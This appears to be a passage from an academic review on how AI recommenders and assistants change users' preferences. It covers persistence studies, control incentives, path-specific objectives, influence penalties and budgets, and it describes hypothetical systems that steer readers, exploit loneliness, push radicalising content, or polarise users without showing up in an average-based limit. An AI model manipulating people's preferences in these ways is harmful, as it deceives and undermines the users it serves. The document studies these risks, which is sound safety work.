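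Both problems affect the drift-and-noise model. A researcher can't estimate a variance from a single difference, so they have to pool differences from many people, or from many pairs of weeks for the same person. With 100 people and normally distributed steps and noise, the drift estimate in the example would have a standard error of about 0.0005, half the size of the drift. With 1,000 people, it would be under 0.0002. Pooling people also assumes that they all drift at about the same rate.

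The noise also has to be independent from one measurement to the next. Suppose it partly reflects a low mood that lasts a couple of weeks, so the noise in adjacent weeks has a correlation of 0.5. The variance after one week is then only 0.011, while the variance after ten weeks is still 0.030. The same calculation gives a drift variance of 0.0021, about twice the true figure, because part of a passing mood is counted as lasting change. People who remember their last answer and repeat it cause the same error, since their answers agree more at short intervals than at long ones.

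The steps must also be independent. If a preference tends to return to its usual level after each disturbance, differences eventually stop growing. They have to stop at some point anyway, because a share cannot go below 0 or above 1.

The assumption that the steps average zero matters most for the study of AI influence. If an app raised every user's preference for short videos by ten points, the average would change but the spread of the differences would stay the same. A researcher who looked only at variances would miss this change, so she has to examine the average too. Even both measures together would show only that preferences had changed, not why.

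### What repeated measurements have found

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, in which people chose which of two patients should receive a transplant, followed two smaller studies by Boerstler and colleagues. Participants in those studies could attend up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Every session repeated the same six comparisons but changed the order of the patients and of the facts about them. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

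Both teams measured response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that match the answer they gave most often. In the second study of 2024, response stability was at least 99% for the three comparisons on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for the three controversial ones. One of the controversial comparisons was between an underweight patient who would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent, and an obese patient who would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. Participants were almost evenly split on it, but the average person gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to every repeated comparison.

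These percentages look higher than those an ordinary retest would give. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time and the answers are independent, any two of those answers will differ 24% of the time. The percentages also can't fall below 50%, because the more frequent answer makes up at least half. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 59% over 20 repetitions and 66% over six. People in the 2025 study who attended three sessions saw each repeated comparison six times, so their average instability of 20% should be compared with the 34% that a coin would produce, not with 50%.

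Boerstler and colleagues found, as the later study did, that people changed their answers more often on close calls. People also took about one to five seconds longer, on average, over answers that departed from their usual one, so haste is an unlikely explanation. But as Boerstler and colleagues note, a person who is indifferent between two patients may pick either on different days without having changed her mind. Response stability therefore cannot distinguish indifference from a preference that moves back and forth.

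Model stability is meant to capture change in how a person decides. For each session, Boerstler and colleagues fit a statistical model to all 60 choices, then check how often the models from two sessions predict the same choice on new comparisons. In the second 2024 study, the models from one person's sessions agreed about 80% of the time. To find out how much of the disagreement came from the fitting, the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule. Models fitted to separate sessions of those answers agreed 89% of the time, so perhaps half of the disagreement within a person would have appeared even if the person had been perfectly consistent.

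Models of different people agreed 73% of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person on different days. This comparison makes people look less consistent with themselves than they are, because models fitted to fewer choices contain more error. The researchers used all of a participant's sessions to fit each model they compared between people, but only one session to fit each model they compared between days.

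Keswani and colleagues corrected for agreement by chance:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two session models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if each predicted at random with its usual frequencies. If two models agree 85% of the time and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.7. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, as it would if preferences drifted, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

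The two measures can give different results for the same person. When Keswani and colleagues split their 404 participants at the median of each measure, 55 had unstable answers but stable models, and 49 had the reverse. The first group may have kept the same priorities but wavered on close calls. The second may have changed their priorities in ways that the six repeated comparisons did not reveal. These labels are relative, because a split at the median always puts about half the participants in the unstable group, however consistent they all are.

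Instability also made people harder to predict. AI models trained on a single person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For the unstable group, errors tended to grow as the number of choices between the training data and the test increased. These figures may understate instability in the wider population, because the analysis kept only those of the 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

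Over longer periods, results depend heavily on what researchers ask. Participants in *PRISM-X* had each written a statement on how an AI model should behave. About 22 months later, 488 of the 530 agreed or strongly agreed that their statement still held. Daily use of language models in the group had risen from 5% to 32% over that time, so their stated preferences seem to have lasted through a large change in experience.

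But the participants saw their old statement before they answered. They may have wanted to appear consistent, or found the statement acceptable even if they were unlikely to write it again. A general request for honesty could also fit many different rankings of actual replies. When the researchers then invited changes, 248 people edited their statement. Since only 42 had not agreed with it, at least 206 edited a statement they had just accepted. Some edits only corrected spelling or wording, while others added exceptions or removed a rule. The participants' agreement is good evidence that people still accepted what they had once written. To test whether they would give the same answer again, the researchers would have to ask them to write a new statement before showing them the old one.

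In *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), computer science researchers used an AI system that writes reports on scientific literature. The system suggested ways to tailor each report, such as adding a section on datasets, and the researchers accepted or rejected the suggestions. Five months later, 18 of them repeated this for four of their earlier questions.

The study measured agreement by F1, here the average of one score for accepted suggestions and one for rejected suggestions. The score for accepted suggestions is twice the number accepted both times, divided by the number accepted the first time plus the number accepted the second time. The score for rejected suggestions is calculated the same way. F1 is easy to misread as the percentage of answers that match. Suppose a researcher accepts 20 of 30 suggestions each time, with 15 accepted both times and 5 rejected both times.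 The scores are 30/40 = 0.75 for acceptances and 10/20 = 0.5 for rejections, so F1 is 0.625, although 20 of the 30 answers (67%) match.

People's later choices matched their original ones with an overall F1 of 0.672, where random guessing gives about 0.5. Individual scores ranged from 0.434, no better than chance, to 0.945, which means nearly identical choices. Each individual score rests on about 30 suggestions, so the extremes are uncertain. Given a person's other past selections, OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted the original choices about as well (0.664) as the person's own later choices did.

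The participants also gave reasons, which the kidney studies did not collect for each choice. One participant first wanted the report to begin with definitions of fall detection because they suited the intended audience. Five months later, the same person rejected the suggestion, explaining that they already knew what a fall is. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to a change in who would read the report. The person may always have preferred definitions for outsiders and none for experts, in which case the choice changed without any change in the preference behind it. A persistence test therefore has to hold the purpose fixed as well as the wording, but people may not remember their purpose after five months.

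### What persistence leaves out

None of these studies involved an attempt to manipulate participants, so they show only how far people's answers hold up without a known push in one direction. How long AI-induced changes last is a separate empirical question. Whatever the answer, the main objection to defining stability as persistence is that a preference instilled by manipulation can last for life, while a sincere one can disappear within a week.

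If the conspiracy content in Carroll and colleagues' example had changed Bob permanently, weekly tests that began after the change would show a perfectly stable preference. The students in the job experiment show the reverse. Nobody deceived them, and they presumably meant it when they rated a private office more highly while choosing the job that offered one, but most of that increase faded within a week. Someone who spends a month wanting nothing more than to sit with a dying friend also has a preference that will pass, and it would be strange to give it less weight for that reason.

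A defender of the definition can reply that the first test should come before the system has had any influence. Comparing the two tests would then reveal Bob's change, but also every change he would have made anyway, including those he made for good reasons. The comparison can't tell these changes apart. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about or on what the person thinks of it, and the definition includes neither.

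Making persistence a target for developers would also reward the wrong things. A news app might lock in readers' preferences for years by never showing them anything unfamiliar. And if a rule protected only lasting preferences, a shopping assistant could exploit passing ones. For example, it could play on a customer's loneliness at two in the morning to sell her something expensive that she may no longer want by breakfast. She would have paid for it even though her lasting preferences hadn't changed.

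Whether Mara's preference counts as stable depends on which dates are compared. Her share of long articles fell from 70% to 40% while she used the assistant and recovered to 55% without it. If stability means keeping the same option on top, her preference was stable between the first and last measurements but reversed between the first two. Measured by how often she chose long articles, her preference fell 30 points and recovered 15, so at least half of the change was passing. The other half may be lasting, or may need more than a month to fade.

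The figures for one person are also less reliable than they appear. If each of Mara's percentages came from 25 choices and her preferences drifted as in the model, the variance of a difference over 13 weeks would be 0.013 from drift plus 0.020 from sampling error, or 0.033 in total, which makes the typical difference 18 points. A change at least as large as her 30-point fall, in either direction, would then happen about one time in ten without any assistant. With 250 choices per measurement, the typical difference would be about 12 points, and a change as large as hers would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

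More choices would make it clearer that Mara had changed, but not whether the assistant changed her, because a persistence test does not compare her with similar people who never had the assistant. If she had stayed at 40% after losing the assistant, the test would have counted her new preference as lasting, just like one she had formed on her own.

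## Stability as resistance to unintended side effects

A persistence test shows whether a preference lasted, regardless of what an AI system did in the meantime. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead defines a person's preferences as stable if a system that gains nothing by changing them is unlikely to harm them by accident.

The definition is part of their account of delicate state, their term for a part of the world that is both subtle and manipulable. Something is subtle if it is hard to write a reward for it. This may be because there is no accepted ranking of the alternatives, as with political views, or because the developers don't trust themselves to describe one. Sometimes the law forbids rewarding a system for the result, as when influencing the price of an asset would count as market manipulation. Something is manipulable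 if deliberate action can easily make it worse. Preferences are often both, because few people would want a developer to decide which preferences are right, and someone who set out to distort them might well succeed.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate stability with a puzzle box. The box is manipulable because it opens easily when someone presses the right spots, and stable because a person can fumble with it, or even use it as a mallet, without opening it. They suggest that political beliefs may also be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. This is a hypothesis, and experiments would need to test whether real preferences withstand accidental influence.

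Farquhar and colleagues also compare the idea with the difference between safety and security in computing. A program that makes people type "Delete my_repo" before it erases a project prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. A secret password would help with both. Stable but manipulable preferences are safe but not secure, and for these they propose removing the AI system's reason to attack them.

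This kind of stability is different from persistence. A taste may last for decades only because nothing disturbed it, and a carelessly designed app could then ruin it in a month. A taste that changes every year can still count as stable, as long as the changes do no harm. Farquhar and colleagues want to spare developers from having to say which preferences are good, but nobody can tell whether a side effect is harmful without some view on that.

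### When a system gains by changing someone

An accident and an attack can look the same from outside, so the account must include a way to tell whether a system gains from its influence. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first directly affects the second. The items are the system's decisions, its utility (the reward it tries to maximise), and other facts about the world. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reports that researchers have also applied such diagrams to deception and to recommenders that polarise their users.

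Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a causal diagram of a recommender whose utility is clicks. The choice of posts affects clicks both directly and through its effect on the user's opinions.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced the formal definition of a control incentive to correct an earlier one, which had counted anything the system would benefit from controlling. Under the earlier definition, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even though it had no means to do so. The newer definition covers only what the system can affect through its decision.

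Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. There is one over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative action $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}]$$

The right side is the total reward the system can expect, given what it observes, $\mathbf{pa}$. The left side is the total reward it can expect if it acts as before but $X$ takes the value it would have had under action $d$. If the two sides differ, part of the reward comes through $X$.

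In an invented example, a news app can either "steer" a reader or "serve" her. Steering pushes her towards stories that are easy to supply. It earns the app 2 now and 10 later, because her tastes shift. Serving gives her what she already likes and earns 5 now and 5 later. Ordinary training picks steering, because it earns 12 in total rather than 10. If the app steered but the reader somehow kept the tastes she would have had under serving, the app would earn only 4 later. Its total would fall from 12 to 6, so it has a control incentive over her tastes.

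Developers often don't know such numbers, but they can still use the diagram. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over $X$ if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. In their recommender, the chain runs from posts through opinions to clicks. The diagram alone doesn't show whether the incentive actually exists or how strong it is. The definition also deliberately excludes side effects. If an app changed a reader's tastes in a way that never affected the app's reward, the two sides of the formula would be equal.

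### Scoring actions as if tastes had not moved

Farquhar and colleagues remove the control incentive by changing how training scores the system's actions. The developer chooses a default action, such as listing stories in order of publication, and estimates how the reader's preferences would develop under it. Training then scores every action as if her preferences had taken that course, whatever the action really does to them. Everything else responds to the action as usual. Apart from a constant, the resulting path-specific objective is

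$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\, a}$$

This is the total reward if the system takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate state $\mathbf{Z}$ takes the values it would have had under the default action $\bar a$. Holding $\mathbf{Z}$ at those values cuts every chain in the diagram from the action to the person's preferences.

Suppose the reader's tastes would not change under the default. Steer then scores 2 + 4 = 6 and serve scores 5 + 5 = 10, so the app serves her.

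A system trained this way can still respond to changes that it did not cause. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained on the path-specific objective, with the person's position as the delicate state, takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. The news app would offer gardening stories to a reader who took up gardening after moving house, but it would have no incentive to get her to take up gardening.

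The objective also discourages harmless influence. A comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes a recommender that suggests five posts in a row to a user, who leaves as soon as one doesn't interest them. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on each post about cats. They have a 40% chance of clicking on a first post about pandas, but if they do, they become fond of pandas and click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97. If the user's opinion of pandas stayed fixed, the panda posts would get about 0.66, so a system trained on the path-specific objective shows cats, even though few people would mind coming to like pandas.

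### An action that does harm by accident

Now suppose the news app has a third option, "alarm", which shows frightening stories. It earns 6 now and would earn 5 later if the reader's tastes took their default course. But as a side effect, it makes her less interested in news of any kind, so it earns only 3 later.

| Action | Reward now | Later reward in reality | Later reward with default tastes | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
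|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | 2 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Serve | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Alarm | 6 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 11 |

Alarm scores highest under the path-specific objective, by 11 to 10. The damage to the reader's tastes doesn't affect the app's score, because the score leaves out any gain or loss from changing them. Removing the incentive to steer the reader therefore exposes her to a harm that ordinary training would have discouraged by ranking alarm last. The method is safe only if actions like alarm are rare, which is what Farquhar and colleagues mean by requiring stability.

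Clickbait that destroys a user's trust creates the same problem. If the developer treats her trust as delicate and scores each action as if that trust stayed at its current level, the system shows clickbait first, just as a system that looks only one step ahead would. The developer might therefore leave trust out of the delicate state, so that losing it still reduces the system's reward. But the system could then also increase its reward by building trust, including trust it didn't deserve.

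### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation built by other researchers, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks chose which articles to show, and users clicked with a probability that depended on their interest. When users clicked, their type became more loyal and so appeared more often. By assumption, users also became more interested in whatever they saw.

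The networks learned to predict what users would click on. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. This selection created the incentive to change users, because a network whose users became more predictable would score better later and be less likely to be replaced.

The researchers changed only the score that decided which networks survived, calculating it as if users' preferences had followed a default course. They tried three defaults: preferences frozen at the start, preferences as they would develop under random recommendations, and a fixed rule that slowly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic. Over 100 runs, all three defaults reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The defaults had little effect on loyalty, which the researchers had deliberately not treated as delicate.

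The drift slowed but did not stop. Preferences moved even when the recommendations were completely random, because users came to like whatever they saw. They moved faster when the recommendations were accurate, since an accurate network keeps showing people the same topics. A recommender with no incentive to narrow its users' tastes can therefore still narrow them by making accurate recommendations.

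The researchers built this instability into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how real users behave. But it shows that the method can work as designed while people's preferences still drift. Farquhar and colleagues also could not say how much of the drift was bad, because they had no account of how users' preferences should develop.

### Why the score is hard to calculate

A simulation can run the same user twice, once with each action. Outside a simulation, the path-specific score generally depends on events that cannot happen together. Suppose an alarming story keeps a reader on the app for another hour. The extra hour brings in clicks, which should count towards the score. It also affects her tastes, but the score should be calculated with the tastes she would have had if she had closed the app, and she cannot both stay and leave.

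A randomised experiment does not solve this, because each reader experiences only one of the two actions. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proof that experiments alone can't determine such effects, except those that extend only one step ahead. Developers have to add assumptions, for instance about how a person's behaviour under one action would relate to her behaviour under another. In the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) notes that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, in their 2022 study of induced preference shifts, found one natural set of assumptions that makes the estimate possible.

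A rough estimate still removes the control incentive, as long as the estimate does not depend on what the system does. If a developer misjudges how a reader's tastes would have developed, the app may make poor recommendations, but it still gains nothing by steering her. Keeping the estimate independent takes care, because a model of her tastes built from her clicks may already reflect the app's influence. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how many clicks each post gets when users see it on its own. According to another comment on the Alignment Forum, learning from one post per user would leave the developer with far less data.

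### Systematic influence without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman criticised an earlier version of this approach in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). They started from a patented technique for selling items in mobile games. The game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference, and buys it. To discourage this, a developer could score each match as if the player still had her original opinion of the weapons.

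This works in the first case. The opponent can carry a plain longsword or a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful. With her original opinion she would buy the cheaper one, so the system expects the same sale from both matches. It gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword, but it loses nothing either.

In their second case, the expensive weapon is a mace. Watching an opponent use a mace raises the player's opinion of maces and also starts to teach her how to fight with one.

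| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Her opinion of the weapons | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Unchanged | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Now favours the mace | Mace |
| Mace, as the score requires | Mace | Unchanged | Unknown |

The last row never occurs in the data, so the system has to predict what the player would buy. Two rules fit the data perfectly. If the system has learned that purchases follow opinions, it predicts the longsword and the method works, but if it has learned that they follow skills, it predicts the mace and keeps matching new players with mace-wielding opponents. Armstrong and Gorman trace the problem to mutual information, meaning that the player's skill reveals something about her opinion. More data might include a few players who learned to use the mace without changing their opinion of it. But they might be unusual, such as an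 artist who buys the mace because it looks good, and the system would then treat everyone like the artist.

In the comments on the post, the researchers behind the diagrams agreed that something can be open to influence without a control incentive. They had added "instrumental" to the term "control incentive" partly to distinguish these incentives from side effects. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than that, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player.

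The mace case depends on a wrong prediction, but a system can influence someone systematically even when all its predictions are right. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising. A system that treated her beliefs as fixed and predicted her interest perfectly would keep showing it to her. Her beliefs would move steadily in one direction, just as they would if the system were trying to radicalise her.

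One remedy for the mace case is to hold the player's skill fixed as well as her opinion. A comment under the post warns that each further variable held fixed makes the system less able to do its job, until the developer might as well choose opponents at random.

### What later work adds

Carey's thesis defines side effects separately, in terms of impact incentives. A system has an impact incentive over a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the system benefits from the change. In the news app trained on the path-specific objective, alarm creates an impact incentive over the reader's tastes but no control incentive. An impact incentive is possible whenever both the variable and the utility are downstream of the decision in the diagram. Preferences meet this condition in almost any recommender,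 so the test will rarely rule out an impact incentive over them.

Developers can limit such impacts by subtracting a penalty for moving the variable away from the baseline. If the app loses 3 points whenever it changes the reader's tastes, steer falls to 9 and alarm to 6, so serve scores highest with 10. With a penalty of 1, steer would still score highest. Carey points out that a penalty gives the system a new control incentive, because it gains by keeping the reader's tastes close to the baseline. It might discourage a new interest that she would have developed for her own reasons. Carey therefore prefers the path-specific objective when users should be free to develop new interests. A penalty suits cases where the developer wants active protection, for example against political extremism spread by other people's posts.

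Both incentive tests start from a diagram that someone has to draw, which is why *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls control-incentive analysis descriptive. Carey shows that two diagrams of the same system, behaving the same way, can give different results. A common kind of learning system estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows the whole system pursuing reward, the system has a control incentive over the future state of its surroundings. If it shows only the part that picks the highest estimate, the effect on the future counts as a side effect and there is no control incentive. A regulator who relied on the test would have to specify how developers must draw the diagram, or they could remove an incentive from the analysis without changing the system.

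Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that a trained system may not separate a person's beliefs from their preferences, as a diagram may do. They also argue that a control incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little training, and a language model may imitate manipulative passages in its training text without being rewarded for it. *MONA*, whose method removes control incentives over later steps by shortening the horizon, similarly warns that a model may pursue a strategy because of the "character" its developers gave it, even if reinforcement learning never rewarded that strategy.

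Few researchers have put these ideas into practice. According to Carey, this is because the developer needs to know either how the system represents its influence on people or how their preferences would develop naturally. Most leading systems do not use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive.

### Whether anyone can show that preferences are stable

Farquhar and colleagues say that proving stability is an open challenge. A single harmful side effect shows that preferences are unstable, but no number of harmless trials rules out a later harmful one. Anything that can be manipulated is also unstable under some conceivable behaviour, since a system could take the manipulative actions by chance. They conclude that stability is a matter of degree and has to be established by observation in each case. They think it most plausible for things that developers can isolate, such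 as the software that calculates a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. Two years later, Carey still called it an open question when a variable can withstand unintentional influence.

Mara's case shows that such observations would have to come from an assistant that gains nothing by changing people's preferences. While she used the assistant, she picked long articles less often than similar people without it. If the developer had trained the assistant to gain nothing by changing her reading tastes, this gap would be evidence that her tastes were unstable, since she did not want to read less. If the assistant gained more when she preferred short videos, the same gap would suggest that her tastes were manipulable, but it would not show how stable they would be without that incentive. To find out, the developer would have to remove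 the incentive and try the assistant again on people like her.

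## Stability as closeness to what the person would have wanted without the system

A person's preferences can also be called stable if they change but stay close to what they would have become without the system. For example, after three months with the assistant, Mara was choosing long articles less often than before, but so were similar people who had never used it, which suggests that her preferences would have changed anyway.

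This definition detects two kinds of influence that a persistence test can miss: a permanent change in what someone wants, like the one imagined for Bob, and the prevention of a change that would otherwise have happened, as when a news app keeps a reader's tastes the same. The drawback is that someone has to estimate how the person's preferences would have developed without the system.

### A formal definition of influence

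In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues made the idea precise. They assume that the system has an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which it does nothing at every step. The person's state of mind $\theta$ still changes for other reasons and passes through some sequence $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1})$. Because chance plays a part, many sequences are possible, each with its own probability under the inaction policy. Carroll and colleagues call this set of probabilities the natural reward evolution. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it leads to different probabilities:

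$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Suppose a reader has a 30% chance of becoming interested in cycling this year without a certain app and a 45% chance with it. The app influences her, although if she becomes interested, nobody can tell whether she would have done so anyway. Timing also matters because the definition compares whole sequences. An app that gets her interested in April rather than June has influenced her, even if it makes no difference by July.

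Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. This includes influence that is only a side effect, which the definition of a control incentive leaves out. Their example is a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. It gains no reward by changing its users' preferences, so it has no control incentive over them. But if random behaviour shifts those preferences, the objective still creates an incentive for influence. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because many real settings do not seem stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, so accidental influence can also do harm.

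### Why a ban on all influence often permits only inaction

A developer could turn the definition directly into a rule. Carroll and colleagues do this with their constrained real-time objective:

$$\text{maximise}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{\text{RT}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $U_{\text{RT}}$ is the total real-time reward, so the system serves whatever the person wants at each moment, but it may use only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. This rules out showing Bob conspiracy content, and also nudging Diana to exercise, because the nudge would energise her and so change what she wants. Doing nothing is an optimal policy under this objective in all five of the paper's examples, and the only optimal policy in most of them.

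The rule is so strict partly because $\theta$ includes beliefs and moods. Telling a traveller that her train leaves at 9:40 changes a belief, so it counts as influence. The rule also requires the probabilities to match exactly, so an app that raises the reader's chance of becoming interested in cycling from 30% to 30.1% breaks it. A system could still do work that its user never notices, such as compressing her backups. If the developer limited $\theta$ to preferences, an assistant could answer the traveller, but a successful reading tutor would still break the rule.

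A looser rule lets the system act freely but scores its actions by the preferences the person would have had without it. The path-specific objective works in a similar way. However, such a rule does not keep the person close to those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but never pursues it. He would keep this ambition without the assistant, so the rule scores the assistant highest for motivating him to start. But Derek hates living as a poet, so by acting on the preferences he would have had, the assistant has replaced them.

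### Penalising induced shifts

If requiring zero influence is too strict, a developer can measure how much influence a system has and penalize the system for it. In their 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues proposed doing this before deployment.

Their method starts from records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what people picked. A neural network uses a user's history to estimate what she will prefer at the next step. Nobody can check that estimate directly, so the researchers assume a rule that links preferences to choices and train the network until the choices it implies match the real ones. They can then use the network to simulate a user and forecast how a new recommender would change people. The recommender offers the simulated user items, she picks one, her choice is added to the history, and the process repeats.

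Carroll and colleagues judge the forecast by comparing it with "safe shifts", which are courses that preferences could take and that they are willing to trust. They flag anything far from these, rather than trying to define good changes. One candidate, which they call very crude, is for preferences to stay as they were at the start. The other is the natural course, which is ideally how a user's preferences would develop if she could take in all the available content and choose freely. They approximate it by how her preferences would develop if a recommender offered her items at random.

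The distance from a safe course is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item she picks at step $t$ under the new recommender, $u_t^{\pi}$ is her preferences then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what they would be on the safe course. Each product is the item's value to her. If she values a video at 8 but would have valued it at 3 on the safe course, that step adds 5 to the distance. Oddly, negative differences cancel positive ones. If the recommender left her jaded, so that she valued something at 2 instead of 5, that step would add −3 and cancel part of a shift elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues note that other distances could replace this one.

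They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. A user's preference was a direction on a circle, and everyone started in roughly the same place. The researchers made users more predictable in two other regions of the circle, so that a recommender could gain by moving them there. With the penalty, a recommender had to maximise the total value of users' picks by three sets of preferences, giving each equal weight:

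| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement (first column of figures). It did so by driving users into one region of the circle, where they valued items that had negative value under their initial or natural preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. The penalised long-horizon recommender has the highest sum, as expected, because its training maximised that sum. The drop in engagement of almost 30% is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it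 large.

Those figures come from recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves. A real developer would have only the learned model. When the researchers trained and scored recommenders with that model, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one, and its estimated sum of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. But the model greatly overestimated the sum for the unpenalised recommender, the one a safety check most needs to catch, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

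### An influence budget

A penalty lets a system buy influence with enough engagement. Kanwal and Tran instead set limits that no amount of reward can override. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance, so $\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the gap at step $t$. A policy is admissible only if

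$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t$$

$B$ is the influence budget for the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap on the gap at each step. Kanwal and Tran do not specify a value for either.

Mara's case shows how the limits work. Her preference is her share of long articles, and the gap is the difference between that share and the average among similar people without the assistant. The monthly figures are invented, like the rest of the case:

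| | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | A month after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 70% | 62% | 51% | 40% | 55% |
| Similar people | 70% | 67% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Gap | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Suppose the budget for the three months is 0.30 and the cap is 0.25. Every gap is below the cap, but together they total 0.37, so the assistant exceeds the budget. It had used 0.17 by the end of the second month, which left room for a gap of at most 0.13 in the third.

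The baseline also splits Mara's 30-point fall into two parts. Similar people fell by 10 points, so she would probably have fallen by about that much anyway, and the other 20 points are induced change. A month after she lost the assistant, 5 of those 20 points remained, so three-quarters of the induced change was temporary. The rest may last or may need longer to fade. A persistence test could show only that she had regained half of the 30 points.

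The figure of 20 is still a rough estimate for one person. If Mara's shares came from 25 choices each and her preferences drifted as in the earlier drift-and-noise model, chance alone would typically put her at least 15 points from the average of similar people after three months, so a gap of 20 would not be unusual. With 1,000 users of the assistant and 1,000 similar people without it, the uncertainty in the average gap would be less than one point. A developer can therefore check a budget much more reliably for a group than for one person.

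### Testing the formula

The per-step cap limits the size of the gap between a person's preferences and her baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. Under a cap of 0.25, a system could move a reader from 25 points above her baseline one month to 25 points below it the next, a swing of 50 points, without breaking the cap. Another system that moved her away from her baseline by only one point a month would break the cap in month 26.

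A real speed limit has to compare one month's gap with the last, including its direction. Where preferences are numbers, the signed gap is $g_t = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]$, and the limit is

$$\lvert g_t - g_{t-1} \rvert \le \sigma$$

Mara's gap grew by 0.05, 0.07 and 0.08, so her assistant would pass a speed limit of 0.10 a month, while the 50-point swing would fail. The limit should apply only to movement away from the baseline, or Mara's recovery, which closed the gap by 0.15 in a month, would violate it. The cap on size remains useful because a system that stays under the speed limit could still move someone any distance, given enough time.

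The formula also averages before it measures distance, so opposite effects cancel. Suppose that 1,000 readers all choose long articles half the time. A system pushes 500 of them up to 70% and the other 500 down to 30%. The average is still 50%, so the gap is zero if the developer applies the formula to all the readers together. A system could polarise its users' political views in the same way without using any of its budget. Applying the formula to each reader separately helps only if the system's choice of direction is predictable. If the system chooses up or down at random with equal probability, each reader's expected preference is still 50%.

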